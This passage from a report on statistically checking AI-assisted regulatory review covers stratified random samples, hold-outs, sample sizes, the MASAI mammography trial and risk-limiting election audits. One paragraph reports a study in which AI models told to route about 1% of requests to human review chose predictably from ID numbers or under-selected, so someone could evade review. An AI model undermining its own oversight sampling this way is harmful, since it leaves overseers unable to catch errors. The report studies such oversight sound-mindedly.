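| All firms | 100,000 | 320 | | 21 | 4,125 |

An estimated 4.1% of firms are in breach. Without the weights, the director would have divided 21 by 320 and reported 6.6%, because the sample contains so many firms from the AI's list. She also learns that just over half of the estimated breaches are at firms the AI never proposed, which she could not have learned by reviewing only its list. But the figure is rough, and a more precise one would require reviewing more cases. If the reviewers had found no breaches in the low-risk group, the estimated total would have been 3,500, and if they had found two, it would have been 4,750.

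The AI's role in forming the groups does not bias this estimate. If the AI wrongly rates a dangerous firm as low-risk, that firm can still be drawn, and it then counts 625 times. Poor risk scores, even randomly shuffled ones, make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. However, the office must fix the groups and the chances of selection before the draw, and then review the firms it draws. It must also start from a complete register. If AI software has already deleted firms it classed as inactive, those firms cannot be drawn, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

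A draw from groups formed by AI still uses AI to help select cases. An office that wants no AI at any stage, or that wants to be able to repeat the draw during an outage, can group firms by size and industry instead, though it would probably lose some precision.

The office also should not ask an AI model to make the random draw. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. One came close to the right rate but chose predictably from the requests' ID numbers, so a sender who knew the rule and controlled those numbers could have avoided review. The others selected too few requests. All four did much better when the researchers supplied a random number with each request, but an ordinary random number generator can make the whole selection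 without an AI model.

### What random selection costs

Random selection uses reviewers' time on firms that mostly comply. The 320 unaided cases leave the inspectorate enough time for 19,200 AI-assisted reviews. At the usual rate of 8%, those reviews find 1,536 breaches, and the random sample finds another 21. The total of 1,557 is 43 fewer than the 1,600 the inspectorate would have found by working through the AI's whole list. Half of the sampled firms were not on that list, so 640 listed firms go without a review, compared with 480 if the director had drawn all 320 cases from it. The inspectorate would miss fewer breaches if it skipped the firms the AI ranked lowest.

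The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses machine learning to identify high-risk returns for audit, as *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes, but it also audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program. The IRS uses this sample to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train one of its main risk scores. Training that score on the random sample instead of on ordinary targeted audits avoids the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to check.

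Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether the agency could combine both jobs. Because these audits had already established what each taxpayer owed, the researchers could rerun those years under different selection rules. Each rule selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, with the results available a year later. The table shows the unpaid tax found under each rule and the resulting estimate of average underreporting across all returns. The error is the average over 20 repetitions, and the spread is how much the estimates varied across those repetitions.

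| Selection rule | Unpaid tax found | Error in the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, plus some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draws weighted towards risky groups | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

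Choosing every audit at random would have given up about 70% of the revenue. It would also have put more honest taxpayers through an audit, which Henderson and colleagues note can seem unfair and harm later compliance. Always choosing the highest predicted amounts brought in the most money but gave a badly biased picture of the population. Adding a small share of random audits removed more than half of that bias.

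The last rule in the table works much like the inspectorate's sample. A model predicts the underreporting on each return, and the office groups returns by prediction, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and draws at random within each group. Inverse weighting then produces an estimate that is right on average, and the rule brings in about 5% less revenue than pure targeting. But any one estimate could easily be 30% too high or too low, and reducing that spread lowers revenue further. With another setting, the researchers reduced the spread to 24.5% and still found $40.5 million.

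The success of pure targeting is also a reason not to take the urn model too literally. The urn model uses only the district each violation came from, whereas the tax model used 500 pieces of information about each return. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the tax model's mistakes and the changing mix of returns kept causing it to select ordinary taxpayers, so it continued learning about them by accident. They warn that this may not happen in a larger population. The tax model also began with two years of random audits, and an office with only targeted records cannot start that way.

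*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found a less favourable result for pure targeting in simulations of insurance claims. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, its model could fail to learn what fraud looked like, however many claims it investigated. When it drew claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, the model appeared to learn correctly. The simulated fraud followed a simple formula of the kind the model assumed, so the size of the effect at a real insurer is uncertain. But weighted draws gave up little in Henderson and colleagues' test, and an office can't know in advance whether its model will explore enough by accident.

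OSHA allocated some workplace inspections at random, which allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, to measure what inspections achieve. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most instead of choosing at random, and nearly that many by going where it expected the most injuries.

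In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, Johnson and colleagues conclude that OSHA should use machine learning to choose its inspections. Their own evidence is a reason to keep some inspections random, because random allocation made the inspected and uninspected workplaces comparable. If OSHA had always gone to the most dangerous sites, a simple comparison would have shown more injuries at inspected workplaces than at others, and inspections might have seemed useless or even harmful. As workplaces and hazards change, the agency will need new random inspections to tell whether its targeting still prevents injuries.

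## How many cases to review, and what they cost

The director's random sample of 320 firms gave her an estimate of 4,125 breaches among the 100,000 firms she supervises. With a sample that small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 2,000 to 6,200. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving this range would take four times as many cases, or 1,280. At 10 hours per case, that would occupy eight of her 50 reviewers all year. She can review fewer cases if she asks a narrower question.

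### When reviewers find no errors

To estimate how often AI-assisted review wrongly clears a firm, she can draw n cleared cases at random and have people review them again without AI. If the true error rate is p, the chance that they find no missed breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the reviewers find no missed breach in 300 cases, she can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of cleared cases contain a breach that an unaided reviewer would have found.

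The inspectorate clears 18,400 cases a year, so an upper bound of 1% still allows for up to 184 missed breaches. The AI-assisted reviews in the example miss 400, or 2.2% of cleared cases. At that rate, the chance that 300 cases would all come up clean is about 1 in 700. The upper bound rises to about 1.6% if the reviewers find one missed breach among the 300, and to 2.1% if they find two.

Finding no breaches in a small sample is weak evidence that breaches are rare. If the reviewers had found none at the 80 low-risk firms in the director's random sample, the upper bound on the breach rate would have been 3/80, or 3.75%, so nearly 1,900 of the 50,000 low-risk firms could still have been in breach.

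### Comparing separate groups

With a hold-out, the director compares the share of unaided cases in which people find breaches, p₁, with the share of AI-assisted cases, p₂. The number of cases she needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are really the same. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. (The winner's margin has a similar effect on the size of a ballot audit.)

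Ten percent of the inspectorate's cases involve a serious breach. If unaided reviewers find all of them, while AI-assisted reviewers find breaches in only 6% of cases, as they did after the supplier's bad update, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0564) / 0.0016, or about 720 cases per group. Before the update the AI-assisted rate was 8%, and distinguishing 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 cases per group. If unaided reviewers miss some breaches and find them in only 9% of cases, distinguishing that from 6% takes about 1,200 cases per group instead of 720. Raising the power to 90% adds about a third to any of these figures.

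The formula assumes two groups of equal size. But the inspectorate already reviews thousands of cases with AI, and comparing the hold-out with all of them removes most of the chance variation in the AI group's rate. The hold-out then needs only about 450 cases to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 6%, and about 1,900 to distinguish 10% from 8%. A hold-out of 320 cases would have about a two-in-three chance of revealing the bad update, but only about a one-in-five chance of revealing the 400 breaches a year that the office was already missing before the update.

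These figures are for a full year of cases. To detect the bad update within three months, the director would need about 470 held-out cases every quarter, which would take seven full-time reviewers.

### Reviewing the same cases twice

In a hold-out, one group may contain more offenders than the other by luck. Double review avoids this because both reviewers see the same firms. Only the cases on which they disagree reveal which way of working finds more. If d is the share of cases on which they disagree and g is the gap between their finding rates, the number of cases needed is

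n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g²

This is the sample-size formula for McNemar's test, which medical researchers use to compare two tests on the same patients. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, for example, applied it to two ways of screening cancer patients in Nairobi for malnutrition.

Suppose both reviewers find a breach in 5% of cases, only the unaided reviewer finds one in another 5%, and only the AI-assisted reviewer finds one in 1%. The unaided reviewer again finds breaches in 10% of cases and the AI-assisted reviewer in 6%. They disagree on 6% of cases, and the formula gives about 290 cases. The director can expect about 17 disagreements, with only the unaided reviewer finding the breach in about 14 and only the AI-assisted reviewer in about 3. If the two ways of working were equally good, each disagreement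 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 attempts. The analyst should choose the version of the test in advance. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact conditional version has considerably less power than the standard one, so it needs more cases.

The number of cases saved depends on how often the reviewers disagree. If only the unaided reviewer found a breach in 8% of cases, and only the AI-assisted reviewer found one in another 4%, the gap would still be 4 points, but the director would need about 590 cases. She won't know the rate of disagreement in advance, so she should start with a pilot of perhaps 100 cases. A low rate would not prove that the reviewers are accurate, because they also agree when they miss the same breaches.

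### Converting cases into staff

The table converts the samples into full-time posts. It assumes 6 extra hours for each held-out case and 10 for each double review, and excludes the time needed to settle disagreements. The last row also assumes that both reviewers find a breach in 7% of cases, only the unaided reviewer in 3%, and only the AI-assisted reviewer in 1%.

| Aim | Design | Unaided cases | Extra hours | Posts, out of 50 |
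|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that at most 1% of cleared cases hide a breach | Second review, no errors found | 300 | 3,000 | 1.9 |
| Tell 10% from 6% | Hold-out, equal groups | 720 | 4,320 | 2.7 |
| Tell 10% from 6% | Hold-out against all other cases | 450 | 2,700 | 1.7 |
| Tell 10% from 6% | Double review | 290 | 2,900 | 1.8 |
| Tell 10% from 8% | Hold-out, equal groups | 3,200 | 19,200 | 12.0 |
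| Tell 10% from 8% | Hold-out against all other cases | 1,900 | 11,400 | 7.1 |
| Tell 10% from 8% | Double review | 780 | 7,800 | 4.9 |

An office of this size has enough staff to monitor for a large deterioration. Monitoring for a small one would take a tenth of its staff even under the least labor-intensive design, so the director would do better to pool several years of results.

The hold-out also reduces the number of breaches the office finds. In the 4,320 hours that a 720-case hold-out takes, reviewers could have closed 1,080 more cases with AI and found about 86 breaches in them. Working without AI, they find about 14 more breaches in the held-out cases than they would have with it, so the net loss is 72 breaches a year. But a bad update that nobody notices causes the office to miss 400 breaches a year, so the hold-out makes up for its own losses if it prevents one such year in every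 five or six.

### The best size for a hold-out

The power calculation gives the smallest hold-out that can detect a given problem. It leaves out the people who go without the AI's help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who proposed hold-outs for updating medical risk scores, include them by writing the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of people and n is the number held out. k₁ is the average harm to someone treated without the score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to someone treated with a score trained on n held-out people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but by less with each added person. The best n is where the harm from denying one more person the score equals the total benefit that holding out that person brings to everyone who still receives it.

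The researchers worked through an example with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed that doctors would update the score every five years in a population with 400,000 pregnancies over that time. One method put the best hold-out size at 10,271 women, about 2.6%, and another put it at 13,313. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size seems to matter little near the optimum. The researchers did not have the original patient data and estimated the score's learning curve from synthetic data, so the figures are illustrative.

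The inspectorate could do a similar calculation if it retrained its own model on held-out cases. It loses an average of 0.1 breaches per held-out case (72 lost breaches divided by 720 cases). Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on n cases misses an extra 2/n breaches in every case it handles. The yearly loss is then roughly 0.1n + 40,000/n, which is lowest at about 632 held-out cases. At that point the loss is 126 breaches, half from the hold-out and half from the model's errors. The loss would rise to 154 with 300 fewer held-out cases, but only to 136 with 300 more. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise choosing a hold-out that is slightly too large rather than too small.

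They also show that if a score's error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best hold-out grows only with the square root of the population. With four times as many cases, the inspectorate would need to hold out only twice as many. Large agencies can therefore keep a hold-out at a much lower cost per case than small ones. But the calculation requires k₁ to be finite. If an office considers it unacceptable for even one person to go without the tool, any hold-out is too large.

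### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening in Sweden offers a large real-world comparison of people working with and without AI. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which compared this double reading with a cheaper, AI-supported procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one or the other.

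In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara rated the risk of cancer in each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the rating from the start but had instructions to read the image before turning on the AI's marks for suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so neither group was deliberately given the better readers.

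| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and almost the same number of healthy women had to return for further tests. The extra cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The procedure did not find more of the slowest-growing kind of early, non-invasive cancer. Detecting more of these might have led to needless treatment.

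Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some of them are cancers that the radiologists missed, which makes them the nearest equivalent to the inspectorate's missed breaches. The researchers recruited 100,000 women because the rate of interval cancers is low and they wanted to show that AI support would not raise it by more than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target.

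*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a Lancet press release republished by ecancer, presents the trial's result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. This overstates the evidence, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if AI had no effect. By the formula for separate groups, reliably detecting a true 12% reduction would take more than half a million women in each group. An inspectorate would need fewer cases to detect the same percentage reduction, because missed breaches in its cleared cases are more than ten times as common as interval cancers were in the trial. But a missed breach may never come to light unless someone reviews the case again, whereas missed cancers eventually cause symptoms.

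Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used a paired design, in which the same women's images were read both with and without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI multiplied the number of cancers found by 1.04, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. The interval for the same measure in MASAI was wider, from 1.09 to 1.51, although that trial included almost twice as many women. ScreenTrustCAD's narrower interval illustrates the advantage of double review. The size of the benefit is harder to compare because the trials used AI in different ways, and the paper advises against pooling their results.

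MASAI also gives some reason to continue such comparisons after a tool is in use. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The advantage grew from about 20% at that stage to 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and trust it more, though chance could also explain the change. If they are right, AI-assisted review can improve while the software stays the same, and it could presumably also get worse. The trial's senior researcher, Kristina Lång, called in the press release for continuous monitoring because the AI's influence might vary over time.

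### When withholding a better tool is defensible

If the AI's benefit in MASAI was real, about 75 women in the other group had a cancer that AI-supported reading would have found at that screening, and some of them lost months or years of treatment. The trial was defensible because nobody knew this in 2021. The usual ethical test is clinical equipoise. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* explains that a trial meets this test if expert practitioners would disagree about the preferred treatment even if they all knew the evidence. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent, but women learned of the trial with their screening invitations, and 172 of 106,106 opted out.

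A permanent hold-out is harder to defend. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* argues that equipoise ends once a tool has proved better, and that there is no reason to use a tool that has proved no better. This seems too strict for software that changes. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara with fairly experienced radiologists in one country, and experts could reasonably disagree about another version or another country's programme. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England's health service has begun recruiting for its own trial, EDITH. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). But after a minor update, most experts would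 still expect a proven tool to be better, so a standing hold-out needs further justification.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* finds that a hold-out set is in the interests of the whole population, since a tool that nobody can update safely gets worse for everyone. The strength of this justification depends on what people in the hold-out stand to lose. One Scottish score predicts a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors have other information and time to act, so the paper considers withholding the score potentially acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper concludes that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. But an inaccurate tool also does the most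 harm when a decision is dangerous, so a hold-out is often least acceptable where its results would be most valuable.

Volunteers are unlikely to represent everyone else, so asking for them does not solve the problem. An office could instead withhold the tool from whole branches chosen at random. This treats everyone within a branch alike, but it makes the standard of service depend on where people live.

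In the inspectorate, firms in the hold-out get a slower and more thorough review. Most of the harm falls on people who live or work near firms outside it that reviewers no longer have time to visit. Nobody can ask for these people's consent because nobody knows which firms reviewers would have visited. The director should therefore disclose that reviewers are expected to find 72 fewer breaches when she proposes a hold-out of 720 cases. She should stop expanding the hold-out once a larger one would no longer change any decision.

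With double review, every case still gets an AI-assisted review, so no one is denied the tool. But it still takes extra time, because 290 double reviews take as many hours as 725 AI-assisted reviews.

A cheaper safeguard is to run the AI on held-out cases after the unaided reviewer has recorded a finding that nobody can then change. A person then looks at anything new that the AI flags. If it flagged 72 of 720 cases and each took 4 hours to examine, the check would need less than a fifth of a post. This works for a tax return or a licence renewal, where the office can correct a mistake a week later, but not for a patient with sepsis.

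The office can also limit the hold-out to low-stakes cases, but it then learns nothing from it about dangerous cases, which can't be selected. Drawing from all cases and treating the dangerous ones differently is better. Suppose a tenth of the 450 cases in the hold-out that takes fewer hours involve an immediate danger to the public. The inspectorate could give those 45 a double review and withhold AI from the other 405. This would take 2,880 hours, only 180 more than withholding AI from all 450, and every dangerous case in the sample would still have the AI's help.

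## Paper ballots and risk-limiting audits: a manual check with a known error limit

The inspectorate uses samples to estimate how often AI-assisted review goes wrong. Election officials who check a machine count have a narrower task, because they mainly need to know whether the count produced the right winner. A risk-limiting audit is a manual check of a sample of paper ballots that caps the chance of confirming a wrong election result. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the idea in 2007 (Lovato, 2018, *Risk-Limiting Audits*). The audit checks ordinary vote-counting software rather than AI, but it is a rare case of public bodies routinely using people to check a machine's work with a stated limit on the risk of error.

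### The procedure

According to Lindeman and Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012), the audit needs a paper record that each voter had a chance to verify, preferably a ballot the voter marked by hand. Officials must also be able to show that nobody altered, added or lost ballots after the vote. In practice, at least two officials sign and seal each container and log the seal numbers. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit may be "mere theater" if the custody records are poor.

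Officials then draw up a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each box or batch holds and where it is. If a manifest lists three batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch. Anyone can check that officials fetched the right one.

To choose the ballots, members of the public roll ten-sided dice, usually 20 times. Officials enter the resulting number, called the seed, into a published formula that turns it into a list of ballot numbers. Anyone can then reproduce the list, which nobody could have predicted before the roll.

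People read the chosen ballots by eye, using rules for doubtful marks that officials set in advance. If the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, the audit stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and they may eventually count every ballot. A full hand count replaces the machine result.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever made it wrong. People often mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. If one election in 1,000 had a wrong reported winner, audits with a 5% risk limit would leave at most one wrong result uncorrected per 20,000 elections. The limit holds only if the paper is complete and shows what voters wanted.

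### Why one method needs 310 ballots and another 15,000

Suppose the machines report 51% for one candidate and 49% for the other, a margin of 2%, and officials set a risk limit of 5%. In a ballot-comparison audit, people compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot.

If the reported winner really lost or tied, the machine's errors must add up to at least the whole margin. The worst error on a single ballot is to record a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, which moves the margin by two votes. The reported winner can therefore be wrong only if at least 1% of ballots contain such an error, or if more ballots contain smaller ones. By the rule of three, a random sample of about 300 ballots has only a 5% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of ballots. The standard formula for the number of ballots, n, given in UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting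 Election Audits*, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m/2γ)

Here m is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. The factor γ, set at 1.03905, enlarges the sample slightly so that one serious discrepancy does not force a full count. With m = 0.02, the formula gives 310 ballots if every one matches. The sample grows to about 380 if the machine missed one faint mark for the loser, and to about 650 if it counted one vote for the loser as a vote for the winner.

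In a ballot-polling audit, officials have no machine record for each ballot, so they look only at how the sampled votes divide. The usual method comes from *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012). With a 2% margin, auditors start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.02 for each sampled ballot that favours the reported winner and by 0.98 for each that favours the loser, and stop when the number reaches 20.

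The 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. If the election was a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1. The running total then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. Auditors can therefore check the total after every ballot without exceeding the risk limit. A tie is the hardest wrong result to detect, so the risk is lower if the reported winner clearly lost.

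When the reported result is right, the total grows slowly because 49 of every 100 ballots lower it. It grows by about 0.02% per ballot on average, so reaching 20 takes about 15,000 ballots. In a comparison audit, each matching ballot strengthens the evidence by about 1%, even if it is a vote for the loser.

The comparison sample grows in proportion to 1/m and the polling sample in proportion to 1/m². Halving the margin m therefore doubles the comparison sample and quadruples the polling sample. The table gives approximate sample sizes for a 5% risk limit.

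| Margin | Ballot comparison, if all match | Ballot polling, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 600 |
| 5% | 120 | 2,400 |
| 2% | 310 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 620 | 60,000 |
| 0.26% (Georgia, 2020) | 2,400 | 890,000 |

The number of voters hardly affects the sample size needed unless the sample is a large share of the ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted, with roughly 97 ballots. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected sample for ballot polling was 307 ballots.

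An office needs to budget for audits that run much longer than average. In *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) calculate that with a 2% margin and a 10% risk limit, half of polling audits stop by 8,161 ballots, but one in 100 needs more than 53,646. For offices that draw ballots in large rounds, they also devised a rule that requires a first round roughly half as large as under BRAVO.

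Comparison saves reading but requires more preparation. The machines must export a record of every ballot, and staff must keep the ballots in order or print a number on each one. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* adds that following best practice for the manifest means handling every ballot in the election.<br>

### Colorado's routine and Georgia's full count

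Colorado passed its audit law in 2009 and held its first statewide audit in November 2017. Until then, its counties had hand-counted ballots from randomly chosen machines, however wide the margin. For the 2016 presidential contest they checked about 32,000 ballots. Lovato calculates that a risk-limiting audit with a 9% limit would have needed 117 ballots using the comparison method or 2,139 using the polling method. In Delta County, a 2015 check of 490 ballots took three hours, and he estimates that 11 ballots and 45 minutes would have been enough. The new audits need fewer ballots partly because the limit applies only to selected contests, while the old audit covered every contest.

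Fifty counties used comparison audits in 2017, and 47 of them finished in the first round. Six used polling audits, and three of those needed a second round. The state paid about $100,000 for the audit software, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado’s First-in-the-Nation Risk-Limiting Audits Take Shape Ahead of 2017 Election* (2017). That sum does not include training, staff time or ballot-numbering equipment.

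Colorado was still running the audit in 2025. Colorado Public Radio (2022) reported that the state had tightened its risk limit to about 3% and that no audit had led to a full recount. Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025) reports that officials set the seed on 17 November and the counties finished two days later, and that no audit since 2017 had traced a discrepancy to a malfunction of the voting system. This is good evidence that a manual check can become quick and routine, but little evidence of how the audit would perform if the reported winner were wrong, since Colorado has not had to correct such a result.

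Joe Biden led Georgia's 2020 presidential contest by about a quarter of a percentage point, a margin so small that an audit would have needed a large sample of ballots. Fetching that sample would have been more work than counting every ballot, according to the Carter Center, which observed the audit. All 159 counties therefore counted their ballots by hand, about five million in total, held in 41,881 batches (*Risk Limiting Audit Report Memo*, 2020).

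The hand count gave Biden a lead of 12,284 votes. According to VotingWorks (2020), which helped to run it, the hand count differed from the machine count by 0.1053% in total votes and 0.0099% in the margin. Good Morning America reported that no county differed by more than 0.73%. These differences are small for a hand count. VotingWorks cites earlier research in which hand and machine counts typically differed by 1.0% to 1.5%, and the Georgia Secretary of State cites a 2012 study by Rice and Clemson universities that found error rates of up to 2%.

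Stark (2024), the method's inventor, disputes that the count proved the result. He found that the two machine counts and the hand tallies disagreed substantially, even about how many ballots people had cast, and that the original count included some ballots in Fulton County at least twice. He sees no evidence either way on whether the reported winner really won. The small statewide difference does not rule out such errors, because extra ballots in one place can cancel missing ballots in another. The reliability of a full hand count depends on the records that account for the ballots.

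Georgia had no statewide total for the cost of its hand count or the machine recount that followed, according to Atlanta Civic Circle (2021). SaportaReport found that nine election offices around Atlanta spent about $1.02 million on the two together, including $719,030 in Fulton County.

Georgia has since returned to sampling whole batches. In 2024 its counties hand-counted 442 batches, and 381 matched the machine totals exactly, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Sampling batches takes more work than sampling single ballots, because people must count every ballot in each chosen batch. The work also grows with the number of contests. In November 2026 Georgia audited 20 contests and hand-counted more than a million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms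 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

### The legal position in the United States

As of August 2026, seven states require risk-limiting audits and 36 require traditional ones, which usually check a fixed share of machines or precincts, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. Six more states have piloted risk-limiting audits, and three let officials choose to use them.

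State laws differ most in what they require when a sample fails to confirm the reported outcome. In Colorado, the audit continues until it meets the risk limit or becomes a full hand count, and the result of any recount is binding, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*. Since 2024, state law has required a simpler manual audit if a county cannot carry out a risk-limiting one. Georgia's law sets no specific process for handling discrepancies, according to MIT Election Lab. This is a serious gap, because a risk limit holds only if officials keep counting when the evidence falls short.

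Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026, under a 2021 law. One of the contests was a US Senate race that the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 percentage points, or about 1.19 million votes. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes an activist who objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and wanted a hand count of every ballot. He is wrong about the number of ballots needed, because with a margin that wide, a polling audit at a 5% limit would need only about 420 on average. Another critic wanted officials to check whether the voters were citizens. A risk-limiting audit can't show that, however many ballots it samples, because it doesn't examine who was eligible to vote.

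### Software independence and its weak point

Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed in 2006 that voting systems should be software-independent. In such a system, an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. Officials can still use software to count votes if they can detect its mistakes without relying on it. Voluntary US federal guidelines now include this requirement for new voting systems. Louisiana is the only state that still uses electronic voting machines without a paper trail, according to MIT Election Lab.

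Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar position on constitutional grounds. In March 2009 it ruled that the paperless voting computers used in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional. It reasoned that elections are public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count without specialist knowledge. The court let the 2005 result stand because it saw no sign of error or manipulation, and it did not rule out machines that allow a reliable check. Risk-limiting audits partly meet the court's standard. Anyone can watch the dice and read a ballot, and Lindeman and Stark chose arithmetic that observers can do with pencil and paper. However, few citizens could explain why the arithmetic works.

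Paper ballots protect voters less well when a ballot-marking device prints them from choices the voter makes on a screen. If the device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, auditors will count the wrong vote. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters notice such errors in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), using a mock election in which the machines changed one choice on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. People may take more care in a real election.

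Switching just 1% of the votes in a tied election would create a false lead of 2 points. Among a million voters, that is 10,000 altered ballots, and about 660 people would complain if voters complained at the same rate as in the mock election. Poll workers could give each of them a new ballot but could not easily tell whether the machine or the voter had made the mistake.

A second machine count does not solve this problem. Under a Georgia plan, scanners count a QR code on each ballot on election night, and other scanners later read the printed text. WSB Radio's *Georgia Secretary of State says ballot audit confirms accuracy of November elections* reports that a private firm examined more than 1.5 million ballots after the November 2025 elections. Reading the text can reveal a QR code that does not match it, but cannot show whether the text matches what the voter chose.

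### What carries over to case review

The inspectorate's equivalent of the paper ballot is the original file, with the invoices, laboratory records and photographs as they arrived. If the office keeps only an AI's summary, nobody can later find what the summary left out. The inspectorate also needs a manifest listing its cases. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) treats an accurate manifest, made without relying on the voting software, as critical to a correct audit. A case list that comes only from the AI system would not meet that requirement.

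The inspectorate could also draw its sample at random in public and adopt a precaution from Georgia. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), from Georgia's Secretary of State, reports that the state published a hash of its batch tallies on the day it began auditing its May 2026 primary. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the tallies. The inspectorate could publish a hash of its AI-assisted findings before rolling the dice to select which ones to check, so that nobody could improve the sampled findings afterwards unnoticed.

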